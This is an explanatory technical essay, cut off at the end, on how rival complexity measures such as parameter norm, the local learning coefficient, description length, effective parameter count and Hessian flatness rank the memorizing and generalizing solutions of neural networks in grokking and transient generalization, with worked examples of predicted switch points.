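# Rival complexity measures for ranking the memorizing and generalizing solutions of neural networks

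## Memorizing and generalizing solutions, and five measures of their complexity

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them step by step, usually by gradient descent, to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. A large network can usually reach a low training loss in more than one way. It can memorize the training examples, in which case it does poorly on new ones, or it can learn a rule that also works on new examples. During training, a network can change from one solution to the other, in either direction. Several explanations of this change involve a tradeoff between how well each solution fits the data and how complex it is. They use different measures of complexity, which may not rank the two solutions the same way.

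### A lookup table and an addition rule

The usual small example is addition modulo a prime number. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) to take two whole numbers x and y between 0 and 112 and output the remainder of x + y after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

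A memorizing solution is in effect a lookup table with 3,830 entries. It has no answer for a question outside the table, and a blind guess has a 1 in 113 chance of being correct.

The generalizing solution is an addition rule. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number at an angle on a circle, $2\pi k x/113$ for some whole number k, so that adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. For every candidate answer c, the network computes $\cos(2\pi k(x+y-c)/113)$, which is largest when c is the correct remainder. With a single k, some wrong answers come close to the maximum, so the network sums the cosines for five values of k, which reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The rule does not depend on which questions the training set contained.

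A real network can hold both solutions at once. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorization, gradual formation of the rule, and a cleanup in which the memorizing components fade. A switch therefore changes which solution determines the outputs, but the previous one may remain in the weights.

### Grokking and transient generalization

In grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported, a network switches from memorizing to generalizing long after it has fitted its training data. In the modular addition runs of Nanda and colleagues, training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Their networks did not grok without regularization, which is some added pressure toward small weights or simple solutions.

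In transient generalization, the order is reversed, and the network generalizes before it memorizes. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of input-output pairs in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. A hidden linear function, called the task, generates each sequence, and the network must predict the next output from the earlier pairs. Working out the task from the input in this way, with no change to the network's weights, is called in-context learning. The training tasks come from a fixed list. The memorizing solution predicts by weighing up the tasks on the list, while the generalizing solution is ridge regression, a standard formula that works for any linear task. When the list was of intermediate length, the transformers first approximated ridge regression and later specialized to the list.

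The two settings differ in their loss gap, the difference in average training loss between the memorizing and generalizing solutions. A lookup table and an addition rule can both fit the training questions almost perfectly, but on a finite list of tasks, the memorizing solution has a strictly lower expected training loss than ridge regression. This largely explains why the network eventually memorizes the tasks, but not why ridge regression appears first.

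Calling the two solutions rivals assumes that they are separate mechanisms. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that most explanations of transience posit competing circuits. It finds that in kernel methods, which learn with fixed features, the generalizing solution is a truncated version of the memorizing one that keeps only the Gaussian statistics of the task list (its mean and covariance). If so, the later shift to memorization is closer to filling in detail than to swapping mechanisms. So far, it is only a suggestion that this carries over to networks that learn their own features.

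### Misfit plus complexity

The explanations share a form. Each solution w gets a score,

$$\text{score}(w) = n\,L(w) + C(w),$$

where L is the average training loss, n the number of training examples and C some measure of complexity. The solution with the lowest score should win. The memorizing solution can afford to be more complex, but only by as much as its better fit repays. Its complexity minus that of the generalizing solution is the complexity gap, and the dispute between measures is a dispute over the size of this gap and sometimes over its sign.

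Three versions of C recur. Varma, Shah and colleagues (*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, 2023) derive C from weight decay, a training penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. Carroll and colleagues use the local learning coefficient (LLC) multiplied by log n. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) use the length of a compressed program.

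The form comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose the loss L(w) is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the right answers. Bayes' rule then gives a parameter setting w a posterior probability proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)$, where φ is the prior, the probability before any data arrive. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of this is nL(w) − log φ(w), where the first term measures misfit and the second measures complexity. Each prior therefore defines its own measure of complexity. For example, a Gaussian prior centred on zero penalizes squared norm, and a prior that halves with every extra bit of program length penalizes program length.

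Comparing whole neighborhoods of parameters instead of single points adds a second complexity term. Around a minimum with loss L, parameter settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n have almost no posterior weight. The neighborhood's total weight is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}$ times V(1/n), the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of L. The negative logarithm of this weight is nL − log V(1/n), so a solution with a larger V(1/n) counts as simpler, even under a uniform prior.

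But training by gradient descent follows a single path downhill rather than drawing from a posterior, so the Bayesian form is borrowed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and appeal to an "as-yet-unknown principle" that would play the posterior's role in training. Weight decay is a partial exception, because its penalty is part of what gradient descent minimizes. Still, the minimum of the loss plus the penalty determines where training can settle, not when. To explain the delay in grokking, Varma and colleagues must therefore also assume that networks learn the generalizing solution more slowly.

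The borrowing is also looser for some experiments than for others. In the runs of Wurgaft and colleagues, each training step generates new sequences, so longer training means more data. In modular addition, the model trains on the same 3,830 questions for 40,000 epochs. Because the dataset is fixed, its posterior stays the same throughout training, and training time can stand in for n only by analogy.

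### Parameter norm

The squared parameter norm is the sum of the squared weights, $\|w\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2$. A network with the two weights 3 and 4 has squared norm 25 and norm 5.

Comparing raw norms can mislead. Once a network gets all its training answers right, scaling up its logits (the raw scores it gives to candidate answers) makes it more confident and lowers the usual cross-entropy loss further, and larger logits usually require larger weights. Varma and colleagues therefore compare solutions by efficiency, meaning how small a norm they need to produce logits of a given size. In a ReLU network of κ layers without bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by $c^{\kappa}$. Suppose one such two-layer network has squared norm 50 and logits of size 10, and another has squared norm 32 and logits of size 4. Scaling the second network's logits up to 10 multiplies both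 its outputs and its squared norm by 2.5, giving a squared norm of 80, so the first network is more efficient despite its larger raw norm.

The measure depends directly on the scale of the weights. It also depends on the architecture, since depth changes how large an output a network can produce with a given norm.

### The local learning coefficient

The LLC starts from the volume that appeared in the Bayesian argument. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a small ball around a minimum of the loss and measure the volume V(ε) of settings inside it whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume follows a power law,

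$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

and the exponent λ is the LLC. The whole number m, the multiplicity, adds only a slowly varying correction. When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance costs λ further bits to pin down the low-loss region. With ε = 1/n, the term −log V(1/n) becomes λ log n to leading order, which is the complexity term that Carroll and colleagues use.

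In a regular model, every direction in parameter space changes the model's behavior, and the loss near a minimum is shaped like a bowl. For a loss of $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the parameter settings with loss at most ε form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. The LLC is the exponent d/2, half the number of parameters. It has the same value at every minimum, so it cannot rank a regular model's solutions.

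Neural networks are singular because some changes to the weights don't change the function. A simple example is the loss $(uv)^2$ with two weights u and v, which is zero along both axes. In the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, the share of settings with $(uv)^2 \le \varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12 \log(1/\varepsilon))$, so the LLC is 1/2, with multiplicity 2. The bowl $u^2 + v^2$ has an LLC of 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the low-loss region covers 5.6% of the square for $(uv)^2$ and about 0.008% for the bowl.

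Second derivatives cannot distinguish $(uv)^2$ from $u^2v^4$ at the origin. They are all zero there for both functions, yet the LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) bases its case against curvature-based measures on examples of this kind. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the zero curvatures, but this replaces an infinite estimate of the volume with an arbitrary large one.

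The LLC depends on the data, which shape the loss surface, and on the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate the dependence on architecture with a one-parameter model, $f = w^8 f_1 + (1 - w^8) f_2$, in which $f_1$ is a simple rule and $f_2$ a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes the rule, the loss is an ordinary parabola and the LLC is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the table, the loss grows only as $w^{16}$ and the LLC is 1/16. By this measure, the lookup table is much simpler than the rule. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave better, because their weights act more like source code than like a dial between two prepared answers. Still, the example rules out a general theorem that the LLC is lower for rules than for tables, so the ranking has to be measured.

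The local learning coefficient is hard to estimate reliably. The standard estimator samples weights near the solution by perturbing them at random while pulling them back toward it, then multiplies the average rise in loss by n/log n. Lau and colleagues found that it performed well on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which the true values are known from theory. For most other networks the true value is unknown, and only comparisons between similar models mean much. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings and can even be negative.

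### Description length

Description length counts the bits in a message that conveys the data. In a two-part code the sender first transmits a model and then transmits the data, encoded with the model's help:

$$\text{length} = \text{len(model)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_i)}.$$

The better the model predicts the data, the shorter the second part, so this is misfit plus complexity again, now in a single currency.

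For modular addition, suppose the sender and receiver have already agreed on a list of 3,830 questions, so the sender has to transmit only the answers. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 26,100 bits. The rule can be written in nine characters, (x+y)%113, which take 72 bits at 8 bits per character. Both models get every answer right, so the second part of the message has nothing to correct. With ten questions or fewer, the table would be shorter than the rule.

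Weights are real numbers, and writing one out exactly would take infinitely many bits, so a code for a network has to choose a precision. A finer grid lengthens the first part of the code, which describes the weights, and shortens the second, which describes the data given those weights. For a regular model with n examples, the best grid spacing is proportional to 1/√n, which takes ½ log n per parameter, or (d/2) log n for d parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends this to singular models. The paper constructs a two-part code that gives short codewords to candidate distributions that fill a large volume of parameter space. To leading order, this code is longer than one built from the true data distribution by λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, and to that extent description length and the LLC are the same quantity.

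The practical versions are less closely related. One rounds the weights to ever coarser grids until the loss has risen by a chosen tolerance, then counts the bits per weight. By a rougher argument, Urdshals and colleagues expect that number to grow in proportion to the LLC divided by the number of parameters. Their paper opens with the intuition that memorizing uses a relatively large fraction of a network's weights and a general solution uses only a few, but their theorem does not establish this.

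Wurgaft and colleagues write each idealized solution as a program together with the data it needs, run several lossless compressors on it and keep the smallest file. They use its size as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same output, which no algorithm can compute. This measure doesn't use the network's weights or depend on its architecture, but it does depend on the programming language and the compressor. The rounding measure, by contrast, depends on the actual weights, the grid and the tolerance.

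### Effective parameter count and flatness

The last two measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the solution. Its eigenvalues h are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space. A large h means that a small step in that direction raises the loss a lot.

The effective parameter count is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{h_i}{h_i + a},$$

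where a is the prior precision, the inverse of the variance that the prior allows each weight. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived it for modern networks from work by MacKay in 1992. The formula is easiest to read in a linear model with Gaussian noise. There the variance along a direction is 1/a before the data and 1/(h + a) after, so h/(h + a) is the fraction of the initial uncertainty that the data have removed. A direction with h far above a counts as one parameter and a direction with h far below a counts as none. The sum, in the words of *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), is the number of directions "determined by the data".

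If a solution A has curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, its count at a = 1 is 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 1.5. The count rises to about 2.5 at a = 0.01 and falls to about 0.5 at a = 100, so it depends on the chosen precision a as well as on the solution. It also depends on the amount of data, because in the Bayesian reading the loss is a sum over examples, and more data makes the curvatures larger relative to the same a.

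Flatness also reduces these eigenvalues to one number, usually their sum (the trace) or the largest of them. Small values mean a flat minimum. Random noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace. The largest eigenvalue determines how much the loss rises when the weights move a small, fixed distance in the worst direction. The two measures can rank solutions differently. Compared with a solution B with curvatures 40, 40 and 40, A is flatter by trace (101 against 120) but sharper by largest eigenvalue (100 against 40). With a = 1, the effective count of B is 2.9, almost double that of A.

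Interest in flatness grew out of description length. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), the pioneering papers of the 1990s argued that a flat minimum should generalize better because its weights can be specified with less precision and therefore in fewer bits.

### One function, many parameter settings

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the best-known objection to this argument. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next by α leaves the network's output the same for every input. But this rescaling changes the Hessian: it divides the curvatures within the first layer by α²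 and multiplies those within the second by α². Dinh and colleagues prove that, for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, another minimum computes exactly the same function but has a Hessian whose largest eigenvalue, and hence trace, is arbitrarily large.

The smallest ReLU network has two weights, u and v, and computes v·max(ux, 0). On a single training example with input 1 and target 1, its loss is ½(uv − 1)². The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both fit the example perfectly and compute the same function.

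| Measure | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue (here also the trace) | 2 | 100.01 |
| Effective parameter count, a = 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Bits per weight on a uniform grid, same guaranteed accuracy | b | about b + 5.7 |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the LLC is the same for the two settings. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed positive constants, which alters the volume at a fixed tolerance but not the exponent. The result can fail if the inverse is not smooth. In the model with the eighth power, taking $z = w^8$ as the parameter raises the lookup table's LLC from 1/16 to 1/2, because the inverse of that change is not smooth at zero.

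Some forms of description length stay the same when a network is reparametrized. The code of Urdshals and colleagues assigns codewords to distributions, so two settings that compute the same function share one. The length of a compressed program also stays the same, because the program contains no network weights. The length obtained by rounding the weights does change, hence the 5.7 extra bits. Maddox and colleagues state that their effective count changes under ReLU rescaling, and they compare only models with the same parametrization. However, at a minimum of the loss, an invertible change of variables preserves the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which the effective count approaches as a goes to zero.

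The norm fails the test in the table, but this can be fixed by using the smallest norm among all the rescaled copies of a solution (here at u = v = 1). That minimum is a property of the function and the architecture, and weight decay pushes training toward the copy that attains it. Flatness has no comparable reference copy. According to *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020), methods that shrink the weights should even increase Hessian-based sharpness. Norm and flatness can also rank copies of the same function in opposite orders. In a chain of three weights with product 1, the setting (2, 2, ¼) has squared norm 8.1 and Hessian trace 16.5, while (½, ½, 4) has squared norm 16.5 and trace 8.1. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* reports that no one has found a complete fix for flatness, since rescaling neuron by neuron can still change the corrected measures.

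Flatness can differ between copies of the same function, so without correction it cannot be a reliable predictor of how that function behaves on new data. It may still help predict what training will do. *Flatness is a False Friend* points out that rescaling changes the gradient just as it changes the Hessian, so the same objection would count against gradient descent itself. In the two-weight network, gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 1 near u = v = 1, but only up to 0.02 near u = 10, v = 0.1.

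## How the choice of measure changes the predicted switch

Predicting the switch requires comparing the complexity gap with the loss gap. The memorizing solution has slightly lower loss on each training example, and at some sample size n the total reduction exceeds its extra complexity. That sample size depends on how large the complexity gap is and whether the gap grows with n.

### The free-energy comparison

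Bayesian statisticians call the negative logarithm of a region's unnormalized posterior weight its free energy, F; the lower it is, the more probable the region. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives its expansion for large n:

$$F = n L_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + R_n.$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average training loss at the best parameters in the region, λ is the learning coefficient, m is the multiplicity, and $R_n$ is a random remainder that does not grow with n. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, and the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion. For a small ball around one solution, λ is the LLC. Logarithms are natural, so free energy is measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

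Now write δ for the loss gap (the generalizing solution's loss minus the memorizing solution's), Δλ for the LLC gap, and Δc for the gap in everything else. The generalizing solution has the lower free energy as long as

$$n\,\delta < \Delta\lambda \log n + \Delta c,$$

and the predicted switch is the n at which the two sides are equal. The multiplicity term is small enough to include in Δc. At n = 100,000, log log n is about 2.4, so a difference of one in multiplicity shifts the balance by only 2.4 nats.

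The prior also enters through Δc. A Gaussian prior with unit variance gives each solution a penalty of half its squared norm, which does not grow with the amount of data. In this setting, the LLC and the parameter norm therefore both enter the same formula rather than being strict alternatives, and the norm term matters less as n grows. This holds only if the prior is positive at the solution. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice based on how strongly the parameters affect the predictions, is zero at singularities and raises the learning coefficient to at least d/2 in singular models.

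Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the comparison on a small autoencoder that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. Its weights form regular polygons, which are not memorizing solutions but do trade loss against complexity. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5, and half its squared norm is larger by 2.75. Solving for the number of examples at which the preferred solution switches from pentagon to hexagon gives 601, and posterior sampling showed the switch between 600 and 700. Without the norm term, the same equation gives about 445, so the lower-order terms are not negligible at a few hundred examples. Chen and colleagues also warn against relying on the expansion below about 400 examples.

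### How each penalty grows with the sample size

The LLC penalty grows as log n, and so does a penalty based on the effective parameter count, at least for bowl-shaped minima. In the Bayesian calculation behind that count, a direction whose curvature is k per example contributes ½ log(1 + nk/a) to the free energy, where a is the prior precision. The slope of this term against log n is ½ · nk/(nk + a), which is half of what the direction contributes to the effective count. At a finite n, half the effective count therefore replaces the LLC as the slope of the penalty against log n.

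Description length can stay constant or grow with the number of samples n. Lau and colleagues show that specifying a solution to within a loss tolerance ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. This length is constant if ε is fixed, but becomes λ log n nats if ε shrinks as 1/n, in line with the theorem linking two-part codes to the learning coefficient. The size of a compressed program is also constant if the program does not change as data arrive.

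Curvature contributes a constant. For a bowl-shaped minimum the free energy is

$$n L + \tfrac{d}{2}\log n + \tfrac12 \log\det H$$

plus bounded terms, where det H is the product of the curvatures of the average loss. Two such minima in the same network share the middle term, so only the last term can separate them on complexity. As Lau and colleagues point out, log det H is ill-defined for neural networks, which have directions of zero curvature. A penalty on the trace of the Hessian can behave differently. The trace measures the rise in average loss under weight noise of a fixed variance, so over n examples the penalty grows in proportion to n.

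The weight decay penalty also grows in proportion to n, because it adds (h/2)‖w‖² to the *average* loss and therefore n(h/2)‖w‖² to the total loss. A Gaussian prior of precision a instead adds (a/2)‖w‖² to the total loss, which is equivalent to a weight decay of h = a/n. Keeping h fixed as the dataset grows therefore raises the prior's precision with every new example, so the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the data however large the dataset becomes.

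### One pair of solutions under each measure

Suppose that the memorizing solution's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example, and that it is more complex by every measure:

- its description is 1,000 bits longer at a fixed precision;
- its LLC is higher by 100;
- it uses 200 more effective parameters, each with a per-example curvature equal to the prior precision;
- its squared norm is larger by 500;
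- in 1,000 directions that are curved in both solutions, its curvature is twice as large.

These numbers are invented, so their relative sizes are not evidence about real networks. The table gives the switch that each measure predicts when it is the whole penalty.

| Measure (illustrative gap) | Penalty gap in nats | Switch at loss gap 0.01 | Switch at loss gap 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, fixed precision (1,000 bits) | 693 | n = 69,300 | n = 138,600 |
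| LLC (100) | 100 log n | n = 116,700 | n = 248,500 |
| Effective parameter count (200) | about 100 log n | n = 116,700 | n = 248,500 |
| Squared norm, unit Gaussian prior (500) | 250 | n = 25,000 | n = 50,000 |
| Curvature (doubled in 1,000 directions) | 347 | n = 34,700 | n = 69,300 |
| Squared norm, weight decay h (500) | 250hn | none in n; critical h = 0.00004 | none in n; critical h = 0.00002 |

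With a constant penalty, the switch occurs at n = 693/0.01 = 69,300. With the LLC, it occurs where 0.01n = 100 log n, or n/log n = 10,000, which has to be solved numerically. In every row with a switch in n, the generalizing solution ranks first below the switch and the memorizing solution ranks first above it.

With weight decay h, n cancels from both sides of 0.01n = 250hn, so the same solution has the lower total at every sample size. It is the generalizing solution if h is above 0.00004 and the memorizing solution if h is below. This is the same calculation as in the Gaussian-prior row, because a weight decay of 0.00004 on 25,000 examples equals a prior precision of 1.

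The predicted ranking again switches with the dataset size n if the norms change with the amount of data. A lookup table has to store every example, so its norm may well grow with the dataset. Suppose the squared-norm gap is n/100, which reaches 500 at n = 50,000. With h = 0.00004, the memorizing solution then ranks first below 50,000 examples and the generalizing solution ranks first above. Every other switch in the table goes in the opposite direction. The critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues depends on this kind of growth.

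The rows for description length and the LLC can describe the same geometry. At a tolerance of 0.001 nats, an LLC gap of 100 corresponds to 100 × log 1,000 = 691 nats, or about 1,000 bits. The two predictions differ by 47,400 examples only because the description-length prediction keeps the tolerance at 0.001 nats, while the LLC prediction reduces it as 1/n.

### Differences in order, size and growth

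Two complexity measures can rank the memorizing and generalizing solutions in opposite orders. If the memorizing solution has both lower loss and lower complexity, it is favored at every n and there is no switch. Carroll and colleagues use this to explain why transformers trained on very short task lists go straight to the memorizing solution, which they expect to have both lower loss and lower LLC when there are few tasks to store. A measure that ranked the generalizing solution, ridge regression, as simpler in this case would predict an early generalizing phase that does not occur.

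Reversing the order of the two solutions in one term need not remove the switch if other terms remain. With the LLC gap of 100 alone, the switch comes at 116,700 examples. Adding the norm term moves it to about 143,800 if the memorizing solution's squared norm is larger by 500, and to about 89,000 if it is smaller by 500. If it were smaller by 1,600, there would be two switches: the memorizing solution would be preferred below about 4,800 examples, the generalizing solution from there to about 18,000, and the memorizing solution again after that. A reversed norm can therefore produce a switch toward generalization that neither term produces alone, though the neglected terms might change this result at such sample sizes.

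If the measures rank the two solutions in the same order but disagree on the size of the complexity gap, they predict the same switch at different sample sizes. For constant penalties, the sample size at the switch is proportional to the gap, so doubling the gap doubles it. A compressed file's size in bits may track complexity well without being the right number of nats, in which case the comparison predicts that a switch will happen but not where. Wurgaft and colleagues allow for this by fitting an exponent on the measured complexity. Fitting can correct for many differences in the size of the gap, but rescaling by a positive factor can't fix a measure that ranks the solutions in the wrong order.

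How a penalty grows with the dataset size n determines how the switch point responds to changes in the experiment. Halving the loss gap doubles the switch point under a constant penalty and multiplies it by 2.13 under the LLC. This difference would be hard to detect, since the switch in a real network is rarely sharp enough to locate within 6%. Making the loss gap ten times smaller multiplies the switch point by 10 and 12.1 respectively, which is still only a modest difference. Weight decay is much easier to distinguish from both because, with fixed norms and a fixed h, adding data never produces a switch, while changing h at a fixed dataset size can.

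### Pairs with equal loss

In grokking, both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so δ is close to zero and the left side of the comparison vanishes. Under any single measure, the comparison then favors the simpler solution at every sample size, whether the gap is 1 bit or 1,000, so fixed gaps give no critical n. A measure that ranks the memorizing solution as simpler therefore predicts that the network will not switch to generalization at all.

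The losses don't have to be exactly equal for this to hold. In the modular addition task with 3,830 training examples, a penalty gap of 250 nats outweighs any loss gap below 0.065 nats per example. Combining measures can also restore a critical sample size. With equal losses, an LLC gap of 100, and the earlier squared-norm gap of −1,600, the memorizing solution ranks first below e⁸ ≈ 2,980 examples and the generalizing solution ranks first above that.

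These comparisons rank two solutions without using the number of training steps, so the ranking is the same at step 100 as at step 100,000. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate ranking from timing in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In their account, the LLC ranks regions of near-zero loss by posterior weight, while the optimizer's dynamics determine when a network moves between them. Carroll and colleagues note that their tradeoff, in which falling loss offsets rising complexity, does not cover grokking, where complexity falls. They add that the lower-order terms could bring such transitions into the Bayesian framework. Even then, the framework would predict a critical sample size, not a training step.

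### Sample size and training time

On a fixed dataset, the posterior and the loss surface stay the same throughout training, and only the optimizer's position changes. Chen and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 1,000 examples, well past the predicted switch at 601. By their formula, the hexagon should then be about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon under the posterior, yet they never saw gradient descent move from pentagon to hexagon. The step may be possible but very unlikely, for example because a barrier of high loss separates the two regions. Chen and colleagues conclude that Bayesian and training-time transitions have no necessary relation. They propose a weaker, one-way link, that each transition seen in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their free-energy curves are consistent with this for most of the transitions they observed,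 but the analysis was inconclusive for two, which would occur at very small n.

The evidence better supports using training time as a rough guide to the *order* of solutions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy expansion to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward). In a small gridworld, regret fell in sharp drops while the estimated LLC rose, as expected if training moves from simple, inaccurate policies to complex, accurate ones. This result supports this order but does not provide a way to convert training steps into numbers of samples, and Elliott and colleagues still describe the link to gradient descent as conjectural.

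One way to make the conversion is to treat the randomness of minibatch training as a temperature. A solution's weight then depends on exp(−nβL), where β is the inverse temperature, so n and β affect the loss term only through their product. Reducing the noise during training would then act much like adding data, but if the noise and dataset stayed fixed, nothing in the formula would change from step to step. The long-run distribution of training is also not necessarily the posterior. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models the late stage of stochastic gradient descent and derives a steady state in which the posterior probabilities are adjusted for how accessible each region is. Accessibility also depends on the learning coefficient, so the LLC could affect where training ends up through accessibility as well as through the volume of low-loss parameters.

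Substituting training steps for samples is more natural when every step brings fresh data, as in the in-context learning experiments, but it still requires a conversion. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss falls as a power law, L(N) ≈ L(∞) + A/N^α, and that networks learn less from each sample than an ideal Bayesian learner would. They work out how much the loss falls in N updates, then how many updates the ideal learner would need for the same reduction, and use that smaller number in the comparison.

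The exchange rate can affect the predicted switch more than the complexity measure does. Suppose, again for illustration, that N real training examples are equivalent to only N^0.9 examples for the ideal learner. The description-length switch at 69,300 ideal examples then comes after about 239,000 real ones. This changes the prediction by a factor of 3.5, while replacing description length with the LLC changed it by a factor of 1.7. Observing a switch at the predicted time can therefore support a measure only if the exchange rate is determined independently of that switch.

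Some failed predictions remain whatever exchange rate is used. Because nδ eventually outgrows both a constant and a multiple of log n, the Bayesian comparison implies that the memorizing solution must eventually be preferred on any finite task list. But Carroll and colleagues found that transformers trained on 362 or more tasks reached ridge regression and were still there when training stopped. Training may have been too short, or the networks too small to store the tasks, but Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that selection during training follows a different rule.

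## Modular addition with weight decay: parameter norm and the critical dataset size

In modular addition, the memorizing and generalizing solutions have almost the same loss, so a complexity measure predicts a critical dataset size only if the difference in complexity between the two solutions changes sign as the dataset grows. Parameter norm is the clearest case. Work on it began with the simpler observation that the norm falls when a network groks.

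### A falling norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, recorded the norm of a one-layer transformer as it learned addition modulo 113. The norm peaked while the network was memorizing, then dropped below its initial value when the network generalized.

Liu and colleagues explained the delay by the norm itself. In their account, generalizing solutions lie near some norm $w_c$, while solutions that only memorize are common at larger norms. A network that starts at a norm $w_0$ above $w_c$ soon finds a memorizing solution nearby. The training loss is then almost flat, and only weight decay still moves the weights. With strength γ it shrinks the norm as $e^{-\gamma t}$, so the network reaches $w_c$ after a time

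$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. In the transformer, the time to generalize was indeed inversely proportional to γ over roughly two orders of magnitude.

In another run, Liu and colleagues started the network at 0.8 times its usual initial norm and held the norm there throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. Removing the delay between them doesn't necessarily make a network generalize sooner. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) reports that changing the scale of the initial weights eliminated grokking in modular addition but lengthened the time to final generalization. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* that a network held at a high norm still generalizes, but later, so generalization doesn't require one particular norm.

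A falling norm also doesn't show which solution is simpler, since raw norms are comparable only at equal logits.

### The norm cost of a circuit

Varma and colleagues therefore compare the efficiency of circuits, the mechanisms inside a network that each carry out one of the two solutions. P is the parameter norm a circuit needs to produce logits of a standard size, so a smaller P means a more efficient circuit.

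In a κ-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying the logits by w requires multiplying the weights by $w^{1/\kappa}$, so Varma and colleagues model the norm of the scaled circuit as $w^{1/\kappa}P$. With κ = 3, doubling the logits raises the norm by 26%.

Now suppose that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit produce identical logits on the training questions. The training loss then depends only on the sum of their weights, $w_m + w_g$, and the full objective is

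$$L_{\text{train}}(w_m + w_g) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[(w_m^{1/\kappa}P_m)^2 + (w_g^{1/\kappa}P_g)^2\right],$$

where α is the strength of weight decay. Moving weight from one circuit to the other leaves the training loss unchanged, so the penalty alone determines the best split.

Varma and colleagues prove that if κ is at least 2, the more efficient circuit should get all the weight, and if κ is below 2, both circuits keep some, in proportion to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. For example, suppose $P_g = 1$, $P_m = 2$ and the total weight is 1. With κ = 2, each unit of weight adds 1 to the penalty in the generalizing circuit and 4 in the memorizing one, however much weight each already has, so putting any weight on the memorizing circuit raises the total penalty. With κ = 1, each circuit's penalty grows as the square of its weight. A split of 0.8 to 0.2 then gives a total penalty of 0.64 + 0.16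 = 0.80, which is lower than the 1.00 for the generalizing circuit alone.

### Where the costs cross

The argument for a critical dataset size starts with adding one training example. If the network already answers it correctly, its weights and norm need not change. Otherwise, the weights have to change to fit the example, which on average increases the norm. A generalizing circuit already answers every new example correctly, so $P_g$ should stay constant as the dataset size D grows. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new answer, so $P_m(D)$ should rise.

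For a handful of examples, a lookup table should be cheaper than the addition rule. If its cost keeps rising, it will eventually exceed the rule's, provided that the task has enough possible questions. The critical dataset size $D_{\text{crit}}$ is the crossing point:

$$P_m(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_g.$$

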